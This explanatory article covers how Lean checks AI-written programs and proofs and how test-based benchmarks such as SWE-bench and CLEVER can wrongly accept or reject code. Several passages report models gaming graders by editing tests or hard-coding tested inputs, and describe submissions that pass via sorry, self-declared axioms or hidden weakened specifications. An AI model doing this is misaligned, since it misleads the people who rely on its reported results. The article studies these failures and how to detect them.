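# Proof assistants as automatic graders of AI-generated programs and proofs

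## How a proof assistant checks a program or a proof

A proof assistant is a program that checks definitions, statements and proofs that people or AI models write in it. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are two of the best known. Mathematicians use them to check theorems, and engineers use them to prove that software does what it should. Now that language models write code and proofs in bulk, proof assistants also grade these submissions automatically, without anyone reading them line by line.

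Most automatic grading of AI-written code relies on tests. *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (Fang and Xiong, 2026) contrasts a test suite, which exercises finitely many inputs, with a checked proof, which establishes its property for every input that the theorem covers. To get this wider coverage, somebody must first write down, in a formal language, what the program has to do.

A complete submission therefore has three parts: a specification that formally states what the program must do, an implementation that can be executed, and a correctness proof that the implementation meets the specification on every input. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states the claim to be proved in the general form ∀x, P(x) → Q(x, C(x)). This means that for every input x that satisfies the precondition P, x and the program's output C(x) together satisfy the postcondition Q.

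Take the request "return the larger of two integers". An output r is right for the inputs a and b if r ≥ a, r ≥ b, and r equals a or b. The task needs no precondition, because it makes sense for any two integers. In Lean the three pieces look like this:

```lean
def LargerSpec (a b r : Int) : Prop :=
  r ≥ a ∧ r ≥ b ∧ (r = a ∨ r = b)

def larger (a b : Int) : Int :=
  if a ≥ b then a else b

theorem larger_correct (a b : Int) :
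    LargerSpec a b (larger a b) := by
  unfold LargerSpec larger
  split <;> omega
```

The symbols ∧ and ∨ mean "and" and "or", `Int` is the type of integers, and `Prop` is the type of statements. Everything after `by` is the proof.

### Types that state theorems

Every expression in Lean has a type, and Lean rejects an expression whose type does not fit where it is used. In most programming languages, such a check catches only crude mistakes. For example, the function `larger` has the type `Int → Int → Int`, meaning it takes two integers and returns an integer. A function that always returns 0 can have the same type, so the check would accept it in place of `larger`.

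Lean's types can express much more because they can mention values. Types that do this are called dependent types. Lean's *Programming with Dependent Types* gives the example of a function whose return type is `if b then Nat else String`. Given true, it returns the number 3, and given false, it returns the text "three". A more practical example, from Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Dependent Type Theory*, is `Vector α n`, the type of vectors with exactly n elements of type α. If a function's return type is a vector of length five but its body builds one of length four, Lean rejects the function before anyone runs it.

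Once a type can mention values, it can express a statement about them. In Lean, 3 ≥ 2 is a type, and its terms are the proofs that 3 ≥ 2 (a term is any expression, such as a number, a function or a proof). A false statement such as 2 ≥ 3 is also a type, but it has no terms. Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Propositions and Proofs* explains that expressing an assertion means writing a type p in `Prop`, and proving it means constructing a term t of type p.

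The logical connectives fit the scheme too. A proof of "p and q" is a pair, which the operation `And.intro` builds from a proof of p and a proof of q. A proof of "p or q" consists of a proof of one side, with a label for which side it is. A proof of "if p then q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. For the inputs 2 and 3, `larger` computes 3, so the specification becomes

3 ≥ 2 ∧ 3 ≥ 3 ∧ (3 = 2 ∨ 3 = 3)

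and its proof is a nested pair: a proof of 3 ≥ 2, a proof of 3 ≥ 3, and a proof of the right-hand alternative, 3 = 3.

A proof for *all* integers is also a function. It takes any integers a and b and returns a proof that the specification holds for them. Its return type depends on its arguments, which is why a logic of programs needs dependent types. `larger_correct` is such a function, and `larger_correct 2 3` is a proof of the statement just displayed. Lean checks the function's body once, with a and b left as variables, and this covers every pair of integers.

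Checking a proof is therefore a type check, which tests whether a term has its declared type. The checker works out the type of the proof from the types of its parts and compares the result with the statement. If `h1` has type p and `h2` has type q, then `And.intro h1 h2` has type p ∧ q, and the same kind of rule applies at every level down to the smallest parts. The comparison allows for computation, so `larger 2 3` and `3` count as the same. A mathematician or a model may need months to find the term, but checking it only requires applying these rules.

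Lean's core treats defining a value and proving a theorem the same way. A programmer can even put a function's specification into its return type. In an example from Lean's *Axioms*, the return type of `nextOdd` is the set of numbers that are odd and equal to the input or the input plus one. To define the function, the programmer must supply a number and a proof that it belongs to this set. The same could be done for `larger`, but keeping the specification, implementation and proof separate makes it easier to see which is at fault when something fails. Rocq is based on the same idea. Fang and Xiong explain that its language is both a functional programming language and a logic in which propositions are types and proofs are terms.

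### From the text of a file to the kernel

Lean processes a file through parsing, macro expansion, elaboration, the kernel check and compilation, according to *Elaboration and Compilation* in The Lean Language Reference, the language's official manual. It handles one command (a top-level item such as a `def` or a `theorem`) at a time, in the state left by the earlier commands. An error in the definition of `larger` can therefore cause further errors in the theorem about it, so the earliest message is usually the one to read.

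The parser turns characters into a syntax tree. It rejects text that breaks the grammar, such as an unclosed parenthesis, and reports where the error is and often the symbol that should be there. It does not check types, so a call such as `larger "cat" 7` parses. When parsing fails, the parser marks the missing piece in the tree and continues, so Lean can report more than one error in one run.

The elaborator then turns what the author wrote into full formal terms. It expands shorthand notation and fills in omitted types and arguments that the context determines. Most error messages come from this stage. The Lean Language Reference's *Error Explanations* lists several by name, including those for an unknown identifier and a definition whose type Lean could not infer. The message for the most common error, a type mismatch, shows the offending expression, its actual type and the expected type.

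The elaborator also rejects a recursive function, one that calls itself, unless it can establish that the calls eventually stop. Without this restriction, a "proof" of any statement could consist only of a reference to itself. Lean allows specially marked exceptions, but they cannot be used in proofs.

Few people write proof terms by hand. Most write the word `by` followed by tactics, which are commands that build a proof term step by step. In `larger_correct`, `unfold` replaces the names `LargerSpec` and `larger` with their definitions, `split` divides the proof into the cases where a ≥ b is true and where it is false, and `omega`, a procedure for linear arithmetic on whole numbers, proves both cases. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs*, Lean keeps a list of goals, each made up of assumptions and a statement that still needs a proof. Each goal corresponds to a hole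 in the unfinished proof term. A tactic can solve a goal, replace it with simpler goals or fail, and the proof is complete when the list is empty. If goals remain at the end, Lean reports an error and prints them in the format described in the reference's *Reading Proof States*, with the named assumptions and their types first, then the conclusion.

The finished term goes to the kernel, the small part of the proof assistant that makes the final decision on whether a proof is valid. The kernel infers the term's type from scratch and accepts the theorem only if that type matches the statement. It does not search for proofs or guess omitted arguments. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write their own checkers, connects this design with what the computer scientist Adam Chlipala calls the de Bruijn criterion. Under this criterion, even a complicated search procedure must produce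 its proof as a term in a small language, so a reader can ignore bugs in the search and rely on a small checker. This matters a good deal for grading AI models because a language model is an enormous and opaque search procedure, and a grader can trust its proof without trusting the model.

The elaborator normally catches the author's mistakes before a term reaches the kernel, so a kernel error usually indicates a bug in a tactic or an attempt to bypass the elaborator. The error message identifies the declaration and the rule it breaks, such as the rule that a proof's type must match the statement. Kernels can also contain bugs, so several groups have written independent checkers that re-check proofs exported from Lean.

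Compilation turns the implementation into something a computer can run. Compiled code contains no proofs because Lean erases propositions from it, according to *Propositions* in The Lean Language Reference. The compiler also gets a recursive function with its recursion intact, while the kernel gets a translation. A running program therefore depends on more than a proof does. The trusted base is the usual name for everything that must work correctly for an accepted proof to mean anything. For the theorem about `larger`, it includes Lean's logic, the checker and the computer underneath. Anyone who relies on the compiled program must also trust Lean's compiler and the C compiler behind it.

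A grader receives all of this as a list of messages. According to Lean's documentation, a message has a file name, a starting position, an optional end position, a severity (information, warning or error) and its content. A grader can use this list and the file itself to try to answer three separate questions: whether the file is well formed, whether the proof establishes the statement, and whether the statement is the one intended. Six flawed submissions for the larger-of-two task show how much Lean's output helps to answer each question.

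### Is the file well formed?

The first submission leaves out a word:

```lean
def larger (a b : Int) : Int :=
  if a ≥ b a else b
```

The parser reads `b a` as the function `b` applied to the argument `a`, and reaches `else` without finding a `then`. The error message gives the position of `else` and the missing keyword. The omission is a typo in an otherwise correct function, so a grader that records it as "wrong algorithm" misclassifies the error.

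In the next submission the grammar is fine, but the function returns the comparison itself instead of a number:

```lean
def larger (a b : Int) : Int :=
  a ≥ b
```

The parser accepts this and the elaborator rejects it:

```
Type mismatch
  a ≥ b
has type
  Prop
but is expected to have type
  Int
```

Here the message locates the fault exactly. The first line of the definition promises an integer, and the body delivers a statement.

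According to Lean's *Utilities for creating and recognizing sorry*, when elaboration fails on part of a term, the elaborator logs an error and fills the gap with an automatic placeholder so that it can continue with the rest of the file. This placeholder tends to suppress further errors, and it also suppresses Lean's usual warning about unfinished proofs. A grader that checked only for that warning would accept the file, so it has to check for errors as well.

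Any function from two integers to an integer is a well-formed implementation, even one that returns 0 for every pair. Lean can't distinguish the right functions from the wrong ones without the theorem.

### Does the proof establish the statement?

Suppose a model submits a function that always returns a, along with a proof that deals with the three clauses of the specification one by one:

```lean
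def larger (a b : Int) : Int := a

theorem larger_correct (a b : Int) :
    LargerSpec a b (larger a b) := by
  unfold LargerSpec larger
  refine ⟨Int.le_refl a, ?_, Or.inl rfl⟩
```

The angle brackets build the nested pair. For the clause r ≥ a, which has become a ≥ a, the proof cites a library fact. For the clause "r equals a or b" it picks the left-hand side, a = a. In between stands `?_`, an explicit hole. Lean reports an error with the goal that is left over:

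```
unsolved goals
a b : Int
⊢ a ≥ b
```

The line `a b : Int` gives the only assumption, that a and b are integers. The sign ⊢ marks the goal, which is the statement still to be proved. This goal can't be proved because it is false for a = 2 and b = 3. A person sees this at a glance, and sees from the goal which clause the function violates. Lean's message means only that this proof left the goal open, not that the goal is false. To establish that the function is wrong, somebody has to supply the counterexample, and Lean can then check a proof that the specification fails for 2 and 3.

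Compare a submission with the right function and an inadequate proof:

```lean
def larger (a b : Int) : Int :=
  if a ≥ b then a else b

theorem larger_correct (a b : Int) :
    LargerSpec a b (larger a b) := by
  unfold LargerSpec
  omega
```

The proof unfolds the definition of the specification but not the definition of `larger`. The tactic `omega` does not unfold that definition, so it treats `larger a b` as an unknown integer, which need not be at least a. The tactic fails with the message "a possible counterexample may satisfy the constraints", although no counterexample exists. Adding `larger` after `unfold LargerSpec` fixes the proof.

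This message misled Li Xuanji (2025), who asked on a Lean forum, in *Error message from omega*, about the statement 1 ≤ 2ⁿ, which is true for every natural number n. `omega` had replaced 2ⁿ with an unknown quantity and reported a possible counterexample, which Li at first took as a sign that the theorem was false. Another user replied that the tactic cannot handle powers with a variable exponent. A wrong function can produce the same wording, which is a problem for a grader. If the always-a submission ended in `omega`, after unfolding both definitions, the tactic would again report a possible counterexample, but this time a real one would exist. A failed proof alone therefore does not show whether the program or the proof is bad. Property-based testing can quickly tell them apart by running the program on many generated inputs to look for a counterexample. The always-a function fails on any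 pair with b greater than a, while the correct function passes on every pair.

The fifth submission has the right function and no proof:

```lean
theorem larger_correct (a b : Int) :
    LargerSpec a b (larger a b) := by
  sorry
```

`sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. It lets people sketch a long argument and fill in the parts later. A file that contains it still compiles, with only the warning "declaration uses 'sorry'". The placeholder relies on `sorryAx`, an axiom (a statement accepted without proof) that supplies a term of any type and can therefore prove anything. The always-a function also compiles with `sorry` as its proof, and Lean gives the same warning. A grader that checks only whether a file compiles would give both submissions full marks.

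Lean puts the warning only on the declaration that contains the `sorry`. If the proof of `larger_correct` cites a lemma whose proof is `sorry`, Lean flags the lemma but not the theorem. The editor still shows a double check mark, the sign of an accepted proof, next to the theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. The standard axioms `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound` are harmless, but if `sorryAx` is on the list, the proof is incomplete somewhere.

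Any other name on the list needs a closer look, because a submission can declare its own axioms. It could declare the correctness of `larger` as an axiom and "prove" the theorem by citing that axiom, and the file would compile without the `sorry` warning. Theorem Proving in Lean 4 shows the damage one bad axiom can do by postulating a proof of `False`, the proposition that has no proof, and deriving 1 = 0 in a single line. Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the rest and can only track which theorems depend on it.

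Honest authors seldom do such things, but a grader cannot assume that every author is honest. The manual treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends checking them with comparator, a tool that checks a submission against a trusted file containing only the statement.

### Is the statement the one intended?

The last submission compiles without errors or warnings, has a complete proof and uses no suspicious axioms:

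```lean
def LargerSpec (a b r : Int) : Prop :=
  r ≥ a ∧ r ≥ b

def larger (a b : Int) : Int :=
  a.natAbs + b.natAbs

theorem larger_correct (a b : Int) :
    LargerSpec a b (larger a b) := by
  unfold LargerSpec larger
  omega
```

Here `natAbs` is the absolute value, so the function computes |a| + |b| and returns 5 for 2 and 3. The proof is still valid. Since |a| is at least a and |b| is never negative, their sum is at least a, and the same argument works for b. The specification no longer requires the result to equal a or b, so any number at least as large as both inputs, including 5, satisfies the specification.

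The manual states that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement somebody had in mind. A formal statement is called faithful if it means the same thing as the ordinary-language request. Lean gives no message when a statement is unfaithful, because the request is not in the file. Research on automatic proving often sets this problem aside. Li and colleagues, for example, assume that the program, precondition and postcondition already exist in Lean, and treat the translation of informal requirements as out of scope.

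Parts of the question can be settled by proof. For example, Lean can check a proof that the full specification allows only one output for each pair of inputs. The output r must equal a or b, and it must satisfy both r ≥ a and r ≥ b, so it must be the larger number. The weakened specification fails this check because 5, 6 and 7 all qualify for the inputs 2 and 3. However, a specification of the *smaller* integer would pass, so the check doesn't show that a specification describes the intended function.

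A precondition can also make a theorem vacuous, meaning that the theorem is true only because its precondition can never be met. Suppose the theorem applied only to integers for which a > b and b > a. No such integers exist, so every function would satisfy the theorem, including the one that always returns 0, and a proof of it would give no information about the program.

The fault may also lie outside the theorem statement. `larger_correct` mentions `LargerSpec` by name, so a person who reads only the theorem will not notice that `LargerSpec` has been weakened. *Type Checking in Lean 4* warns that an adversary can do this deliberately, by redefining something deep in the file that no referee will examine or by using look-alike characters to hide the change. The kernel checks such a file correctly, but the reader misunderstands what it proves.

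Some benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI models) have the model write the specification as well. The grader can then require an equivalence proof, which shows that the generated specification requires the same thing as the benchmark's own reference specification. CLEVER, whose grader has four stages, does this. For the larger-of-two task, the reference might be that r equals the maximum of a and b. The three-clause version is equivalent to this reference, but the two-clause version can't be proved equivalent because 5 satisfies it and not the reference. The comparison is only as good as the reference, and a human reader still has to judge whether the reference is faithful.

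An ordinary test reveals the missing clause more directly. It needs no formal specification, only an input and the output a person expects. The proved program fails such a test on the first run when the inputs are 2 and 3 and the expected output is 3.

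## What passing a test suite shows: HumanEval and SWE-bench

Most published scores for AI-written code come from ordinary tests, like the one that exposed the flawed version of `larger`. A grader runs the submitted program on a fixed set of inputs and passes it only if every result matches the expected one. HumanEval, which Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2021, tests single functions this way. The model gets a function's name, its arguments and a short description in English, and writes the body. The benchmark has 164 tasks in Python. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives the length of their solutions as 5 to 50 lines.

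SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses repairs to real software instead. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. Each task starts from an issue, a bug report or request that the developers of one of 12 open-source Python projects have already resolved. The model gets the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch, a set of changes to that code. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass with the developers' fix, so they check whether the patch resolves the issue. Tests in the second group pass both before and after that fix, so they check that the patch has not broken anything else. If any test fails, the task counts as unresolved.

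Some of the original tasks were unfair or unclear, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each task, and kept 500. It released this subset as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and AI developers began routinely reporting scores on it when announcing new models.

Each task is graded pass or fail. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, a review of 33 studies, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) call a patch plausible if it passes its tests, and correct only if it does what the software is supposed to do across its whole range of use. A grader can therefore accept a wrong program or reject a correct one. These errors affect training as well as scores, because developers also train models on test results. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that false acceptances then reinforce faulty behavior, while false rejections penalize correct behavior.

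Adding tests may catch wrong patches that previously passed, but it cannot make the suite accept a correct patch that an existing test rejects. As Wu and colleagues note, if the patches stay the same and every test has to pass, an added test can only shrink the set of accepted patches.

### How often a wrong program passes

Suppose a program gives the wrong output on a fraction p of its possible inputs, and a grader tries n inputs drawn at random. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so all n tests miss it with probability

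(1 − p)ⁿ

A program that is wrong on one input in a thousand passes 10 tests 99% of the time and 1,000 tests 37% of the time. It takes 2,995 tests to bring its chance of passing below 5%.

| Fraction of inputs with a wrong output | Passes 10 tests | Passes 100 tests | Passes 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 35% | 0.003% | practically never |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
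| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% |

A proof leaves no such remainder, however rare the troublesome inputs are.

The formula assumes that the grader draws each input independently, from the same distribution that defines p, and that a wrong output always makes the test fail. The choice of distribution can determine whether the tests find a fault. For example, suppose a version of `larger` returns 0 when its two inputs are equal and is otherwise right. If the grader draws both numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, they match once in a million pairs on average, and 1,000 tests will almost certainly miss the fault. If it draws them from 1 to 10, they match once in ten pairs, and the tests will usually find the fault almost at once. A person writing tests by hand would probably try two equal numbers early on, and a single test with 4 and 4 would reveal the fault. Faults often occur in edge cases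 like this (an empty list, a zero, a repeated element), so a few chosen tests can do better than thousands of random ones. How much better depends on whether the tester thought of the right edge case, which no formula can calculate.

The formula gives the chance that a wrong program passes, which is different from the chance that a passing program is wrong. If half of 1,000 submissions are right and the other half are each wrong on one input in a thousand, about 495 of the wrong ones will pass 10 random tests, so nearly half of the passing programs will be wrong. After 1,000 tests, about 184 wrong programs will remain, or 27% of those that pass.

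A wrong program is more likely to be accepted when a model can write many programs and submit one that passes. A program that is wrong on 30% of inputs passes 10 random tests only 2.8% of the time, but if a model writes 100 such programs with unrelated faults, there is a 94% chance that at least one passes. Wu and colleagues similarly point out that sampling more patches raises the chance of finding both a valid fix and a wrong patch that passes an incomplete test suite.

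HumanEval had too few tests. In 2023 Jiawei Liu and colleagues published EvalPlus, which increased the number about 80-fold. A language model wrote new inputs, and a program varied them to produce more. Preconditions filtered out inputs that a task did not allow, and a reference solution supplied the expected outputs. The larger suites exposed faulty programs that had passed the original tests, but they can still miss rare faults. With purely random inputs, going from 10 tests to 800 would cut the chance of missing a one-in-a-thousand fault from 99% to 45%. CLEVER has since restated HumanEval's tasks in Lean for proof-based grading.

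### Wrong patches that pass SWE-bench

A repair to a large project is harder to test than a single function, and the tests in SWE-bench come from developers who wanted to confirm one particular fix. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The task changes how Django hands a database password to another program. The password has to arrive as text, so the developers' fix converts it first. The original test uses the password "secret", which is already text, so twenty-five AI-written patches passed without the conversion. Those patches fail if the password is a number.

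Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 strengthen the tests for all 500 Verified tasks. It first wrote tests for code related to the fix that the existing tests never ran. It then wrote deliberately faulty patches that still passed, and tests to catch them. The researchers ran the new suites on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, taken from the 30 top-ranked coding agents (systems in which a model edits files and runs commands). The new suites rejected 2,184 of these patches, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

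Including tests aimed at specific faults raised the number of tasks in which the new suites caught at least one bad patch from 198 to 251. A test that runs a faulty line reveals the fault only if it also checks the result that the line affects.

Newer models have the same problem. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of the Verified tasks under the official tests. For each passing patch, an AI auditor then looked for a test that the patch fails and the developers' fix passes. Only 58.2% of the tasks survived. In counts, 425 patches passed and the auditor overturned 134 of them, which is 31.5%. (The paper gives 26.8%, but that is the drop as a share of all 500 tasks.)

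These rates are less certain than they look, because both audits used the developers' fix as the standard, and a patch can differ from it without being wrong. Wu and colleagues discuss an earlier audit, PatchDiff, that distinguished patches that were different from patches that were wrong. It compared 877 passing patches with the developers' fixes and found 260 that seemed to behave differently on some input. The researchers examined 77 of the 260 by hand, judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51. An issue may not specify what should happen on an unusual input. For a more conservative figure, PatchDiff also ran all the tests the projects' developers had written, a broader set than SWE-bench uses, and 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) failed.

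The measured error rate also depends on which patches are tested. *UTBoost* (2025) reports that its added tests showed 92 of 584 (15.7%) passing patches on Verified to be wrong. When Yu and colleagues ran UTBoost's tests on their own collection of 11,041 patches, 105 (1.0%) failed. SWE-bench Verified therefore has no single error rate, though every one of these audits found wrong patches among the passing ones.

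Like a proof assistant, a test-based grader has a trusted base of software that its verdicts depend on, and some wrong verdicts come from that software rather than from the choice of inputs. UTBoost also corrected mistakes in the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs, and this alone changed the outcome for 79 patches on Verified. Wu and colleagues describe an older benchmark in which systems had to repair the PHP interpreter, and the patched interpreter helped judge its own tests.

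METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the reviewers' strictness, because they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had adopted. Some of the rejected patches had bugs, but others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which a correctness proof would not have revealed either. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to comments.

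### Right patches that fail

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after auditing 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that required specific details of the developers' solution. One task is to improve pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function that the developers named `get_annotation`, but the task description doesn't mention that name. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test of its behavior can run. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked behavior that the description left out. For example, one task describes a single issue in SymPy,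 a mathematics library, but its tests check three issues because the developers had fixed them together.

OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model struggled with them, which is where false rejections were most likely, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. Still, the faulty tasks number 82, or at least 16% of the 500. METR found far fewer false rejections, though its sample was small and came from three projects. The maintainers in its check reviewed patches that the grader had rejected on 27 issues and found valid ones on only one issue.

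The other reason for dropping the benchmark was that the projects are public and models have seen some of the solutions in training. When OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three other models, each could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. The resulting patch may be good, but a pass obtained this way gives little information about how the model would do on a new problem. Overly strict tests also favor models that have memorized the original fix. Epoch AI, a research group that tests models, now tags the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

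OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place, then audited that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. An AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. The faults include overly strict tests and tests that accept incomplete fixes. The news site The Decoder describes a task whose instructions call for one space where the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions will fail.

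Yu and colleagues had the same problem when they strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified. They inspected their new tests and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks enforced details of the developers' fix, so they had to correct these tests before computing their results.

### Programs written to fit the tests

The formula for random tests does not apply if the program's author can see the tests. A program that only stores the expected answers will pass the tests even though it is wrong on almost every input. *The Verification Horizon* treats this as a special case of false acceptance.

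Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models pass tests without doing the task in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered tests to contradict the task description and told the models to follow the description, so a model that did the task correctly would fail. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks in one version based on SWE-bench, but only 2.9% in the corresponding version of LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming problems. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to, and some wrote code that recognized the tested inputs.

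These rates depend heavily on the setup. The models could read and change the test files and had up to ten attempts. Hiding the tests, as SWE-bench does, brought the rate close to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the unaltered tasks. On another set of altered LiveCodeBench tasks, a stricter prompt that told the model to stop and report faulty tests cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. *EvilGenie* (2025) found some gaming by all three commercial coding agents it examined, with much more on ambiguous problems. It also found that the rate had fallen over time among Anthropic's reasoning models.

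Zhao and colleagues measured the problem on larger programs. They gave agents 30 tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel, with visible tests for each feature and hidden tests that combined the features. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew with the size of the program, and among the worst tenth of runs it grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but it also includes genuine failures to combine features that work separately.

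An agent that writes its own tests may misread the task the same way in both its code and its tests, so incorrect code can pass even when the agent isn't trying to game them. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed AI-generated tests, but 50 of them (22%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. After the model revised its work against the generated tests, more patches passed them, but the share that failed the hidden tests rose to 25%.

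### The case for tests

Still, most projects have tests and very few have proofs. Ma and colleagues, who argue for formal verification, acknowledge that testing is cheap and can reuse a project's existing tests. Improving those tests can also be cheap. Yu and colleagues spent about $5 for each task whose tests they strengthened.

A test also needs no formal specification, and the one that caught the faulty `larger` didn't use one. The expected output may be wrong, but it is a concrete value that a person can check on its own.

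Tests run the actual program, together with the compiler, libraries and other software it works with. A test may therefore fail only because the grader has a different version of Python, but tests can also expose faults that proofs miss. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software in SPARK, a language with its own automatic prover. The prover accepted all 49,280 statements it had to check, but one program, which set up encrypted connections, combined two pieces of data in the wrong order when computing its keys. Its opening exchange with OpenSSH, a widely used program of the same type, seemed to work, but the first encrypted message failed. This program's proofs covered only run-time errors such as overflows, and nobody had specified the correct order of the data. By running published test cases for larger security settings, Philipp also found a routine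 in another component that was right only for the smallest setting. Random inputs have exposed faults in lean-zip, a program with proofs in Lean. Benchmarks such as VERINA use tests on specifications as well as on code.

When a test fails, the grader gets a specific input and the program's output for it. A failed proof often gives much less information, as with the misleading messages from `omega`. The details of a test failure also help when the test itself is at fault. In the pylint task, the error message shows that the name `get_annotation` could not be imported, and anyone who compares it with the task description can see that the model had no way to determine that name.

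## CLEVER: a grader with four stages

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that makes failed proofs easier to diagnose by having Lean check the specification, the implementation and the proofs one at a time. It restates 161 of HumanEval's 164 problems in Lean, each with a reference specification written by hand. Writing a specification took 25 minutes on average, and a colleague's review took another 15. The benchmark omits two problems because their Python versions handle values of any type, which the team could not express faithfully in Lean, and a third that computes a checksum.

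### The four steps

The model starts from HumanEval's English description of a function and produces four pieces in turn.

| Step | What the model works from | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write a specification | The English description | The specification compiles |
| 2. Prove it equivalent to the reference | Both specifications | Lean accepts the proof |
| 3. Write an implementation | The description, the reference and a few example tests | The code compiles and passes the tests |
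| 4. Prove the implementation correct | The reference and the implementation | Lean accepts the proof |

A problem counts as solved only if Lean accepts both proofs. The reference specification stays hidden while the model writes its own, so the model can't copy it. After that, the model has to see the reference because both proofs refer to it.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) describes each problem as a Lean file that already contains the reference and the statements of both theorems, with `sorry` wherever the model's work belongs. The grader puts the model's pieces into a new file, compiles it and checks that no `sorry` remains. Since the theorem statements come from the benchmark, a model can't pass by proving an easier theorem of its own. As the paper describes it, this check does not cover added axioms. Sosso and colleagues searched for axioms themselves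 when they checked proofs that the grader could not handle.

Lean only accepts or rejects each piece. According to the documentation for the *CLEVER* Python package, the grader returns a pass-or-fail result and an error message, but no diagnosis such as "wrong specification" or "wrong algorithm". Which piece Lean rejects shows where the fault is. If Lean accepts the equivalence proof but rejects the correctness proof, the model's specification matches the reference, and the problem must be in the implementation or its proof. If Lean rejects only the equivalence proof, the implementation satisfies the reference specification, and the problem is in the model's specification or the equivalence proof.

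Compiling is a much weaker requirement than either proof. Any well-formed statement about a function of the right type passes step 1, including a false or irrelevant one. The equivalence proof in step 2 is the real test of the specification. (VERINA, another Lean benchmark, relies mostly on tests for this.)

CLEVER writes its specifications a little differently from `LargerSpec`, which related two inputs to an output. In CLEVER, a specification is a statement about a whole function f and an input x. The equivalence theorem has the form

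∀ f, (∀ x, Reference(f, x)) ↔ (∀ x, Generated(f, x))

where ↔ means "if and only if" and f can be any function of the right type. The theorem therefore states that exactly the same programs satisfy both specifications. Its proof has two directions. The left-to-right direction fails if the generated specification is too strict, so that some program meets the reference but not the generated specification. The right-to-left direction fails if the generated specification is too loose. The weakened specification of `larger`, which allowed |a| + |b|, would fail in this second direction.

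### Adding two integers

Problem 53 is to add two numbers, x and y. It is the only problem on which any system in the 2025 evaluation passed every stage. With names and some proof steps shortened, a complete submission looks like this:

```lean
-- The benchmark's reference specification
def problem_spec (f : Int → Int → Int) (x y : Int) : Prop :=
  ∃ r, f x y = r ∧ r - x - y = 0

-- Step 1: the generated specification
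def generated_spec (f : Int → Int → Int) (x y : Int) : Prop :=
  f x y = x + y

-- Step 2: the equivalence proof
theorem spec_isomorphism : ∀ f,
    (∀ x y, problem_spec f x y) ↔
    (∀ x y, generated_spec f x y) := by
  intro f
  constructor
  · intro h x y
    have hxy := h x y
    simp [problem_spec] at hxy
    unfold generated_spec
    linarith
  · intro h x y
    have hxy := h x y
    simp [generated_spec] at hxy
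    simp [problem_spec, hxy]

-- Step 3: the implementation
def implementation (x y : Int) : Int := x + y

-- Step 4: the correctness proof
theorem correctness (x y : Int) :
    problem_spec implementation x y := by
  unfold problem_spec
  use implementation x y
  simp [implementation]
```

The symbol ∃ means "there exists". The reference requires that the function return some result r and that r − x − y = 0. Thakur and colleagues chose this roundabout wording so that x + y would not appear in it. A comment in the original labels the ∃ part as the requirement that the program terminates, but in practice that part adds nothing, because Lean checks termination separately before a function can be used in a proof. The reference therefore amounts to f(x, y) − x − y = 0.

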